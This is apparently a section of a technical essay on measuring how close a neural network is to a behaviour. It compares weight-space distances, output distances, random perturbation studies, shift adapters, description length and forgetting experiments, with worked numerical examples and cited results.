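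How fast the relative distance falls with width is better evidence of lazy training than its size in one network. For the weights between hidden layers, theory predicts a relative Frobenius change of order 1/√n under feature learning and 1/n in the NTK parametrisation, where n is the width. Because the change shrinks with width in both cases, a report that one network moved by 1% cannot show which one applies. Lee and colleagues measured the 1/n rate, so their evidence for lazy training still holds.

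### Each optimiser has its own distance

One reason to use Euclidean distance with gradient descent in particular is that, as Bernstein and colleagues recall, a gradient step minimises a first-order estimate of the loss plus a penalty on the squared Euclidean length of the step. Among steps of the same Euclidean length, it therefore reduces the estimated loss the most.

Sign descent is the best short step if we instead measure a step's length by the largest change in any single weight. When no weight can change by more than s, moving every weight by exactly s in its own downhill direction lowers the estimate of the loss the most. The matching distance is the largest change that any weight has to make.

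This distance explains why sign descent reached output B sooner in the previous section when B depended on 100 weights instead of one. The Euclidean distance was 10 in both cases, but the largest change in any weight fell from 10 to 1. Neither distance is more correct, but each suits a different optimiser.

### Relative distance, layer by layer

Bernstein and colleagues propose dividing the change in each layer by the layer's norm and combining the layers through a product. For a network of L layers, with changes ΔW₁, …, ΔW_L, their distance is

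(1 + ‖ΔW₁‖/‖W₁‖) · … · (1 + ‖ΔW_L‖/‖W_L‖) − 1.

The product takes depth into account. Changing every layer by 10% gives a distance of 0.21 for two layers and about 3.6 for sixteen. In the paper's experiments on handwritten digits, the loss of a 16-layer network grew roughly exponentially with the relative size of the change, while the loss of a two-layer network grew much more slowly.

Gonon and colleagues use the path metric instead. They multiply the weights along each path from input to output and add up the absolute differences between the two networks' products. Rescaling a unit leaves every product unchanged. The ReLU unit has a single path, so its path metric is the absolute change in ab.

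| Change in the weights | Output at x = 1 | Euclidean distance | Layer-wise distance | Path metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) | stays at 1 | 9.04 | 18 | 0 |
| (1, 1) to (1.41, 1.41) | 1 to 2 | 0.59 | 1 | 1 |
| (10, 0.1) to (10, 0.2) | 1 to 2 | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |

The layer-wise distance is the same for both ways of doubling the output, while the Euclidean distance is not. But the layer-wise distance is 18 for a change that does not affect the output. In layers with many units, it also depends on how large each unit's weights are relative to those of the other units.

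A more serious problem is that the theorem behind it, which bounds the relative change in the output, assumes that no weight matrix or update stretches some directions much more than others. Gradient updates violate this assumption. In the 10,000 × 10,000 example, the layer-wise distance is 0.01, but the output on the aligned input changes by about 100%. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, which shares an author with the earlier paper, identifies this assumption as the flaw.

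If no weight has opposite signs in the two networks, their outputs differ by at most the path metric times the largest input entry (or times 1, if that is larger), and rescaling does not change this bound. The sign condition holds for a small enough gradient step, but a long training run may flip the signs of many weights. The theory covers standard image networks but not attention layers, so it does not apply to transformers. Gonon and colleagues can compute the metric exactly in two passes through the network when one network is a pruned version of the other, but in general those passes give only a lower bound. The path metric still depends on the order of the hidden units.

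### Measuring the change in the output

Fisher distance uses the Fisher information matrix F, which measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to small changes in the weights. A small change Δw has squared length Δwᵀ F Δw. If the output is a number with noise of fixed size, this squared length is proportional to the average squared change in the output, to first order. A small move of the ReLU unit from (1, 1) towards (1.1, 0.9) has zero Fisher length, because the effects of the two weight changes on the output cancel to first order.

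But with a million weights, F has a trillion entries. A common shortcut keeps only the diagonal entries, which treats the weights as if they acted separately. For the same move, it gives a length of 0.14, the same as the Euclidean distance, although the output falls only from 1 to 0.99. The full matrix is also limited, because it describes only small changes. Local estimates can fail badly over long distances. For the two reordered VGG-11 networks, an estimate based on the gradients and curvature at the endpoints predicted a loss barrier of about 3, but the measured barrier was 0.035.

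The more direct approach is to run both networks on the same inputs and compare their outputs. Benjamin and colleagues take the average squared difference over a sample of inputs and use its square root as the distance. A few hundred examples were generally enough for an estimate within a few per cent. Rescaling and permutation cannot affect the result, since they do not affect the outputs. The choice of inputs can, and two networks that agree on photographs of dogs may disagree on everything else. (The next section considers whether this distance predicts forgetting.)

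Output distance, though, discards too much to be a good measure of latency. It measures how different a behaviour is from what the network does now, not how hard the behaviour is to reach. In the two-mode example, raising output A to 1 and raising output B to 1 change the output equally, although B requires ten times the Euclidean distance. If a network's initial outputs are all zero and the labels are 1 or −1, correct labels and coin-flip labels are equally far away on the training examples. A pretrained network and a random one that happen to give the same outputs would be equally far from any behaviour.

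The output distance can still be useful alongside the weight distance, because dividing the weight distance by it shows how far the weights must move per unit of behavioural change. For a single mode of a lazy network, this ratio is one over the square root of the mode's eigenvalue.

### Runs that separate in weight space

Repeated training runs show that the two kinds of distance can be only loosely connected. In *Stuck in a What?*, a small early study of handwritten digits, Lipton (2016) trained copies of a network from identical starting weights with the examples in different orders. The copies ended far apart, and all pairs were about equally distant.

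Benjamin and colleagues trained networks from three random initializations on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The networks' weights started far apart and moved farther apart, while their outputs started in nearly the same place and followed almost the same path early in training before separating. For most of training, the outputs tended to change less in epochs when the weights moved farther.

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) made the comparison on a much larger scale in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, optimiser, regularisation and random seed, and saved about 150,000 sets of predictions during training. Each set is a point in a 450,000-dimensional space, but a three-dimensional map preserved 76% of the structure in the distances between the points.

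Different initializations of the same network followed very similar paths. Architecture made the biggest difference to the path, followed by the optimiser and batch size. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the usual path when they trained on correct ones. Some of this agreement is expected because all the networks were learning the same labels for the same images. On new images, the paths of different architectures were easier to tell apart.

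Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found more lasting differences. They copied a network, slightly perturbed one copy, and trained both on identical batches with all other randomness fixed. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training produced a large loss barrier between the finished networks. The same perturbations had much less effect after just 0.5% of training.

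Reordering the hidden units did not lower the barriers, and the networks' internal representations also differed. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the copies had learned different functions and were not reordered versions of each other. They acknowledge that a better search might find a reordering that lowers the barriers, though they think it unlikely.

These findings are compatible with those of Mao and colleagues, because two networks can follow similar paths in their average predictions while using different internal features and disagreeing on individual images. Whether two runs count as reaching the same behaviour therefore depends on whether the test measures overall accuracy, individual answers or internal representations.

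### Fixing the architecture, start and recipe

A defender of Euclidean distance can reply that researchers don't compare networks in arbitrary coordinates. Standard initializations set the scale of every layer, so a unit won't start at (10, 0.1) unless someone puts it there. Two behaviours reached from the same starting weights with the same recipe also share any arbitrary choice of coordinates. And plain gradient descent trains differently from (1, 1) than from (10, 0.1), so a distance that distinguishes them reflects something about training.

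This reply works for many comparisons between behaviours, but the result then depends on the chosen convention. For the same training run, the weights move less in the standard parametrisation than in the NTK one, by a factor that depends on the layer's number of inputs. With 10 inputs and 1,000 neurons per hidden layer, movement shrinks by a factor of about 3 in the first layer and about 32 between hidden layers. A behaviour that mostly requires changes between hidden layers can therefore look farther away than another behaviour in the NTK parametrisation but closer in the standard one.

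For plain gradient descent, we can fix this problem by dividing each layer's squared movement by its learning rate before adding up the layers. Both versions then give the same total. This doesn't help when comparing different architectures or different starting weights, such as a random network and a pretrained one. In those comparisons, a difference in distance could come from the scale of the weights instead of anything the networks have learned.

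Even with the scaling, permutation and norm fixed, distance may not track differences in function. Among image classifiers trained from a shared start, Kwok and colleagues found higher loss barriers between copies that ended farther apart in weight space. In fine-tuned language models, they found little or no correlation between distance and barrier height.

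## Starting from a pretrained network: tests of the measure

A random network has not been trained on any task, so if it learns a behaviour in few gradient steps or with little movement from its initialization, this mostly reflects how well the architecture suits the task. In a pretrained network, the same result can also occur because earlier training stored the behaviour in the weights. But the task may instead be easy for any network, or pretraining may have made this one quick to learn many things.

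### What pretraining leaves in the weights

The small linear model from the section on feature learning shows how pretraining can make a behaviour easier to learn without leaving any trace in the network's outputs. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, use a version in which each coefficient β is a hidden weight times an output weight, minus a second such product. They pretrain the model on one task and then reset some of the weights so that the two products cancel. The output is then zero on every input, as it was before pretraining, but the hidden weights are still larger for the input features that the first task used.

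Many sets of coefficients fit the fine-tuning data, and gradient flow ends at the one with the lowest total penalty. A small coefficient z adds about z²/(2s) to this total, where

s = 2c · (1 + λ) · (1 + √(1 + (b/c)²)) + γ².

Here b is the coefficient that pretraining gave the same input, and c is the scale of the weights before pretraining. λ compares the original sizes of the two layers and is 0 when they are equal. γ is the size of the output weights at the start of fine-tuning.

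With c = 0.01 and λ = γ = 0, s is about 2.02 for an input with b = 1 and 0.04 for an input that pretraining ignored. The penalty for a small coefficient is therefore about 50 times smaller on the first input. For a coefficient of 1, which is too large for the approximation, the exact penalties are 0.23 on the first input and 1.81 on the second. If γ is 10, the two values of s become 102.02 and 100.04, so pretraining makes almost no difference.

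Anguita and colleagues distinguish four regimes of fine-tuning, according to whether it is lazy or rich and whether it depends on pretraining. Making the hidden weights smaller than the output weights before pretraining helps the network reuse its pretrained features and keep refining them. This works best when the new task needs only some of the old features. The same settings affected how well image networks and small transformers generalized after fine-tuning.

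A test of outputs could not distinguish this pretrained model from an untrained one, but measuring how much fine-tuning each needs can. Pretraining left the model with larger weights on certain inputs, which reduced the fine-tuning needed for every task that relies on them, even though the model never learned the second task.

### Random guesses around the pretrained weights

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, asked how often a random change to a pretrained network's weights improves it. They add independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. The solution density is the probability that this raises the network's score on a task by at least m:

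δ(m) = P[score(w₀ + σε) ≥ score(w₀) + m],

where w₀ is the list of pretrained weights and ε is a list of standard normal random numbers. They measured it with σ = 0.005 on the Qwen2.5 family of language models, which have between 0.5 and 32 billion weights. The density rose with model size for every margin they tried. Most of the successful changes were specialised, improving one task and making others worse.

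Solution density is related to minimal distance, but it is a much stricter test. Suppose that the score changes linearly with the weights and that its gradient has length G. The nearest weights that gain m are then m/G away. A random change alters the score by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σG, so the density is the probability that a standard normal number exceeds

minimal distance / σ.

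With σ = 0.005, the density is 16% at a minimal distance of 0.005 and 2.3% at 0.01, but only about 3 in 10 million at 0.025. These distances are all tiny compared with the length of the random changes, which is about 110 in the smallest model and 890 in the largest. Gradient descent could therefore easily reach a behaviour that random guessing would practically never find. At a margin of zero the density is 50% for every task, so a high density is informative only when the margin is substantial. Real scores are not linear over such long moves, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

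To find out what produces a high density, Gan and Isola used small networks that predict the next value of a one-dimensional signal. They pretrained one network on a mixture of shapes, such as sine waves, straight lines and square waves, pretrained another on straight lines alone, and left a third untrained. They then made 1,000 random changes to each network, with σ = 0.002, and had the networks continue a straight line.

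The random changes barely affected the shape of the untrained network's predictions. After mixed pretraining, they produced many kinds of continuation, including some that followed the line closely. The network that had seen only straight lines was already nearly perfect, so random changes could not improve it. Gan and Isola conclude that good solutions are far from the untrained network's weights. But the failed guesses are weak evidence for that. By the linear calculation, they only suggest that the nearest solution is more than about 0.006 away.

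Gan and Isola also used random guessing as a training method. They scored thousands of random changes to a pretrained network on a small set of examples, kept the best ones (usually 50) and had the resulting networks vote on each answer. The method matched or beat standard methods in most of their comparisons, but it achieved almost nothing when they started from untrained networks.

Some of the gains had little to do with ability. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the method brought a model with 3 billion weights to 86.7%. Gan and Isola attribute 19.0 percentage points of this to problems that the original model had solved but answered in a format the marking program rejected, and another 12.3 points to problems it had got wrong. A behaviour defined by a benchmark score can therefore look latent when the model lacks only the right answer format. Gan and Isola leave open how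 far random guessing can take a model beyond what it could already do.

### Perturbing only the outputs

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced these gains in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* and showed that the gains do not require changing the weights. A language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a number, called a logit, and uses the logits to choose the next token. Dufour and colleagues draw one random number for each token and add that same number to the token's logit at every step, for every question. They repeat this many times with new random numbers, keep the versions that score best on a small set of examples, and let them vote.

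This raised the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion weights, from 63.3% to 81.3% on 500 competition mathematics problems. Perturbing all the weights raised it to 74.7% with the same number of guesses and votes. In a larger comparison with 5,000 guesses per method, Dufour and colleagues found no significant difference between the two methods for 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Each method did significantly better on three of the other six.

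Much of the gain came from voting. With strong models, it was enough to sample ordinary answers with some randomness and take the most common one. Weaker models also needed the selection step, which removes versions that do badly.

These results undermine the geometric explanation of the gains, but not the idea that the ability was already there. If a fixed preference for some tokens is enough to produce the gains, everything else needed to solve the problems must already be in the frozen network. The weight distance for this improvement is zero, because no weight changes.

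The results are also weaker evidence about solution density than about the voting method, because the scores above come from votes among many versions, whereas solution density describes single random changes. Dufour and colleagues accept that there may be useful structure near the pretrained weights and argue only that the gains do not require it.

### Weight distance and forgetting

Fine-tuning a network on a new task often makes it worse at old ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If weight distance were a good measure of how much a network has changed overall, it should predict how much the network forgets.

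Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this in *RL's Razor* by pretraining a small network on handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They then fine-tuned it on the digits alone in many different ways and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothes. For the digits, the network only had to distinguish even from odd, so any even digit counted as a correct answer to a picture of a 4. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure of change explained in a quadratic fit.

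| Measure of change | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL divergence of the outputs | 0.96 |
| Straight-line distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Straight-line distance between hidden activations | 0.55 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, Fisher distance | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

Forward KL divergence compares the output probabilities of the original network, p, with those of the fine-tuned one, q. It is the sum of p · log(p/q) over all possible answers, averaged over inputs from the new task. Suppose the original network gives a picture of a 4 a probability of 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "7". Fine-tuning could raise "4" to 0.99 and lower "7" to 0.01, for a divergence of about 1.2. It could instead raise "2" to 0.98 and lower "4" and "7" to 0.01 each, for a divergence of about 3.9. Both fine-tuned networks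 correctly classify the digit as even, but the second has changed much more.

This explains why reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains the network on answers from another source, which may be very unlike its own. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers among those the network itself produces, so it tends to end at a solution with a low divergence. When Shenfeld and colleagues supplied answers chosen to minimise the divergence, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In their experiments with language models, the link between divergence and forgetting was weaker but still clear, with an R² of 0.71.

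The previous section left open whether distance between outputs predicts forgetting. Here, the straight-line distance between outputs predicts it no better than two of the weight measures, so the choice of output distance matters as much as comparing outputs at all. The table omits the plain Euclidean distance between weights, but this is unlikely to predict forgetting well, given the results for the three related measures.

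Others had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small fraction of a network's weights. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this effect in their own runs to a 16-bit number format, in which a weight rounds back to its old value after a small update. When they used 32-bit numbers, the networks performed the same, but no weights stayed unchanged. Rounding can also distort a measured displacement.

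Forgetting is a different question from latency, though, and weight distance might rank new behaviours sensibly even if it fails to predict damage to old ones. As the previous section showed, a distance between outputs cannot replace weight distance, because it does not measure how hard a behaviour is to reach. These experiments rule out the stronger claim that a network whose weights have moved only a short distance must still be much the same network.

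### Small movements with wide effects

A short calculation with the tangent kernel K shows why that claim fails even in a lazy network. Suppose fine-tuning has to change the output on one example x by r. The shortest weight change that does this has length r/√K(x, x), and it changes the output on another input x′ by

r · K(x′, x) / K(x, x).

For example, let r be 1, K(x, x) be 100 and K(x′, x) be 50. The weights move 0.1 and the output on x′ changes by 0.5. If every gradient were 100 times longer, the weights would move 0.001, but the output on x′ would still change by 0.5. The side effect depends on how well the gradients on the two inputs align, which the distance moved does not measure.

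Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, turn this into a theorem about fine-tuning on a few examples. They define spillover as half the average squared change in the outputs on some other set of inputs, such as questions that fine-tuning was not supposed to affect. Apart from a constant, and with the output scale set to 1, it is at least

(γ · R / S)²,

where R is the initial error on the fine-tuning examples and S is the fastest rate at which a unit change in the weights can alter the outputs on them. γ measures the overlap between the two sets of inputs. Among all the weight changes that fine-tuning can make in the linearised network, γ² is the smallest average squared effect that a change of length 1 has on the other inputs. If γ is zero, some change might fit the examples without affecting anything else, and the theorem promises no spillover.

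The proof uses the lazy-training bound to show that the weights stay close to their starting values, so the linearisation remains accurate and the side effects it predicts do occur. Penalising weight movement doesn't prevent them, because it doesn't necessarily change the directions in which the weights have to move.

The theorem covers gradient descent on the squared loss. It weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, because γ depends on the direction with the least overlap. Awasthi and colleagues experimented with linear and simple nonlinear models, and found that spillover varied with the overlap, not with how similar the inputs were. They suggest that the same mechanism could explain why a language model fine-tuned to use archaic bird names also began to answer unrelated questions like someone from the 19th century. This is plausible, but they have not shown it for language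 models.

### One constant shift per layer

Another way to test for stored ability is to restrict what fine-tuning can change. LoRA, a common method for language models, freezes the original weights and adds a low-rank update to each weight matrix. A rank of 8 means the update responds to only eight directions in its input. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) restrict fine-tuning much more with what they call a shift adapter, which learns one list of numbers per layer and adds it to that layer's output. The numbers are the same for every input and at every position in the text, so any difference between the answers to two questions must come from the frozen network.

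They compared the methods on 18 language models and 17 tasks, mostly text classification and multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 62.0% |
| Shift adapter | 74.6% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 74.5% |
| All weights | 71.8% |

In a model with about 1.5 billion weights, the shift adapter trains 43,008 numbers and LoRA trains 9.2 million. Step counts for the shift adapter would be hard to compare across these experiments, because its best learning rate varied by a factor of 1,000 between models and tasks.

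Gröger and colleagues conclude that the pretrained networks already had the expertise and that fine-tuning only had to activate it. They also split the effect of each trained LoRA into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies. The constant part alone kept 85% of the improvement on the 17 tasks, which supports their view. But 61% of the improvement remained when they removed the constant part, and 84% and 75% remained when they removed it in two other ways. A constant shift is therefore often enough on these tasks, but LoRA does not depend on it completely.

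They also link the size of the target to how often random guessing succeeds. To measure the size, they trained a shift, then scaled and rotated it to see how far they could alter it before it lost half its effect. Randomly perturbing the model's weights improved none of the behaviours in the quarter with the smallest targets, compared with 17% of those in the quarter with the largest.

An experiment with OLMo-2-7B shows when such a shift first becomes possible. Gröger and colleagues took published checkpoints from different points in the model's pretraining and tried to make each one answer in 42 non-Latin writing systems. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA worked for 40 to 42 of them, but the shift adapter worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, LoRA worked for all 42 and the shift adapter for 38 to 41. The constant part of LoRA, used alone, worked for none at 9 billion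 tokens and for 37 to 40 at 105 billion.

The shift adapter shows a difference in how accessible these behaviours were at the two points. With LoRA alone, we would have judged them about equally accessible at both. As with the random transformers of Zhong and Andreas, how accessible a behaviour appears depends on which parts of the network we allow training to change.

### Rules that the base model cannot know

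The shift adapter would be a poor test of stored ability if it could also teach a network something entirely new. Gröger and colleagues tested whether it could, using two arbitrary rules that pretraining cannot have supplied: a cipher that replaces the first letter of the input, and a lookup table that assigns each first letter an unrelated word.

The constant part of LoRA kept 92% of the improvement on rules that the networks could already follow, such as repeating the last word of the input. This fell, as expected, to 84% on the cipher and 64% on the table, but 64% is a lot for a table that no network had ever seen.

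Shift adapters trained directly on arbitrary tables did even better, storing about 200 entries before larger tables started to overload them. So even a match with LoRA does not prove that the network already had the behaviour.

Gröger and colleagues therefore also require the adapter to work on inputs that were not in its training data. After training on 8 entries of the 26-letter table, it answered 28% of prompts that began with a letter it had been trained on, and 0.1% of the others. When it was trained on 8 examples of a trait, such as answering in French or speaking like a pirate, its improvement on new prompts was 59% of what it achieved with 80 examples. This second result is good evidence that the network could already produce these traits.

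However, another of their experiments shows that testing on new inputs is not enough either. The inputs were lists of made-up words, and a random table assigned each possible first letter one of three answers. The shift adapter reached 100% accuracy on lists of new words in all four models. The network already represented the first letter, and training connected letters to answers. The adapter succeeded on new words only because they started with letters that had appeared in training.

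In the same experiment, Gröger and colleagues checked what the network represented before they trained any adapter. They fitted a linear readout, which predicts the answer from a weighted sum of the frozen network's activations. It recovered every rule that the shift adapter could learn. On others, such as the number of vowels modulo 3, both the readout and the shift adapter stayed near chance. A rank-64 LoRA reached 55% and 52% on the vowel rule in two of the models, where chance is 33%, so it could add something that a constant shift could not.

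A cheap behaviour can thus combine old and new parts. In the first-letter task, the feature was old and the rule was new.

### Counting bits instead of steps

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* addresses the same distinction by measuring how much usable information a network takes from its training data. The method relies on a link between loss and message length. An efficient code based on the network's predictions needs 1 bit to send the correct label if the network gives that label a probability of 1/2, and 3 bits if the probability is 1/8.

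Let Lᵢ be the loss on training example i just before the network learns from it, and let L be the average loss of the finished network on new examples. With n training examples, the excess description length is

(L₁ − L) + (L₂ − L) + … + (Lₙ − L).

It is the area between the network's learning curve and the level at which it ends.

Suppose two networks start by guessing the answers to yes-or-no questions, with a loss of 1 bit per question, and end at 0.1 bits per question. One makes the whole improvement after 10 of 1,000 examples, and the other after 500.

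| Case | Total description length | Final loss × 1,000 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improves after 10 examples | 109 bits | 100 bits | 9 bits |
| Improves after 500 examples | 550 bits | 100 bits | 450 bits |
| Random labels | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 bits |

The example also illustrates the paper's argument that standard measures cannot cleanly separate eliciting an ability from teaching one. The first two cases match in accuracy both before and after training. Loss falls whether training teaches a new ability or elicits an existing one. Total description length is highest for the random labels, from which the network learns nothing useful, because the total includes noise that learning cannot remove. Sample complexity, the number of examples needed to reach a given level, is a poor measure of how much ability a small amount of data can elicit.

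Subtracting the final loss removes the noise, but a low excess may not mean that the ability was stored. A simple rule that is completely new to the network might also take only 10 examples to learn. The paper notes that a single example can sometimes settle many bits of uncertainty about which rule is correct. It also notes that learning the answer format causes a brief early effect unrelated to ability. The same confusion between format and ability inflated the GSM8K gains.

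The measure also depends on the training recipe, which is part of the paper's definition. If the excess loss shrinks by a small fixed fraction with each example, halving the learning rate roughly halves that fraction and doubles the excess description length. The excess description length is therefore closer to a weighted step count than to a property of the network alone. It can be negative if training continues so long that the network gets worse on new examples.

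According to the paper, eliciting and teaching follow different patterns as the amount of training data grows, and the definition is meant to explain those patterns. Comparing several dataset sizes should be more informative than a single value, but the comparison still needs a control.

### Stored ability, an easy task or a quick learner

Suppose a pretrained network reaches some behaviour in 50 steps. If a random network with the same architecture and recipe also needs about 50, the task is easy. If the random network needs 5,000, pretraining helped, but we don't yet know how. To find out, we can train the pretrained network on an arbitrary behaviour of the same form, such as a made-up table with the same number of answers. If that takes 60 steps, the network learns behaviours of this form quickly in general, and the 50 steps are weak evidence that it had stored this particular one.

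The most direct comparison uses a second network given the same pretraining minus the data relevant to the behaviour. If this network also needs about 50 steps to learn the behaviour, general features probably explain the first network's speed, but if it needs 2,000, the first network had most likely stored something specific to the behaviour.

Experiments on unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained network, come closest to this design. A network that quickly relearns the removed material may never have lost it. The baseline is the time a network that never had the material takes to learn it.

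In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues pretrained language models on data from which they had filtered text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added only after pretraining. It is therefore hard to attribute the faster relearning of those other models to an easy task or a general aptitude for learning. Much of their knowledge had probably survived the safeguards.

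*Source-Free Class Relearning* found the opposite in image classifiers. The control networks, which were retrained without a class, reached a higher accuracy on that class than the networks that had unlearned it.

Part of this difference could come from how much related data the experimenter removes. Removing one image class leaves many similar images, while filtering out a whole subject can also remove background knowledge that would make the subject easier to learn. A network pretrained on filtered data may then learn slowly because it lacks this background, so the comparison would overstate how much of the specific behaviour the original network had stored. Experimenters could estimate this effect by filtering out a related but different subject and measuring how much that slows learning.
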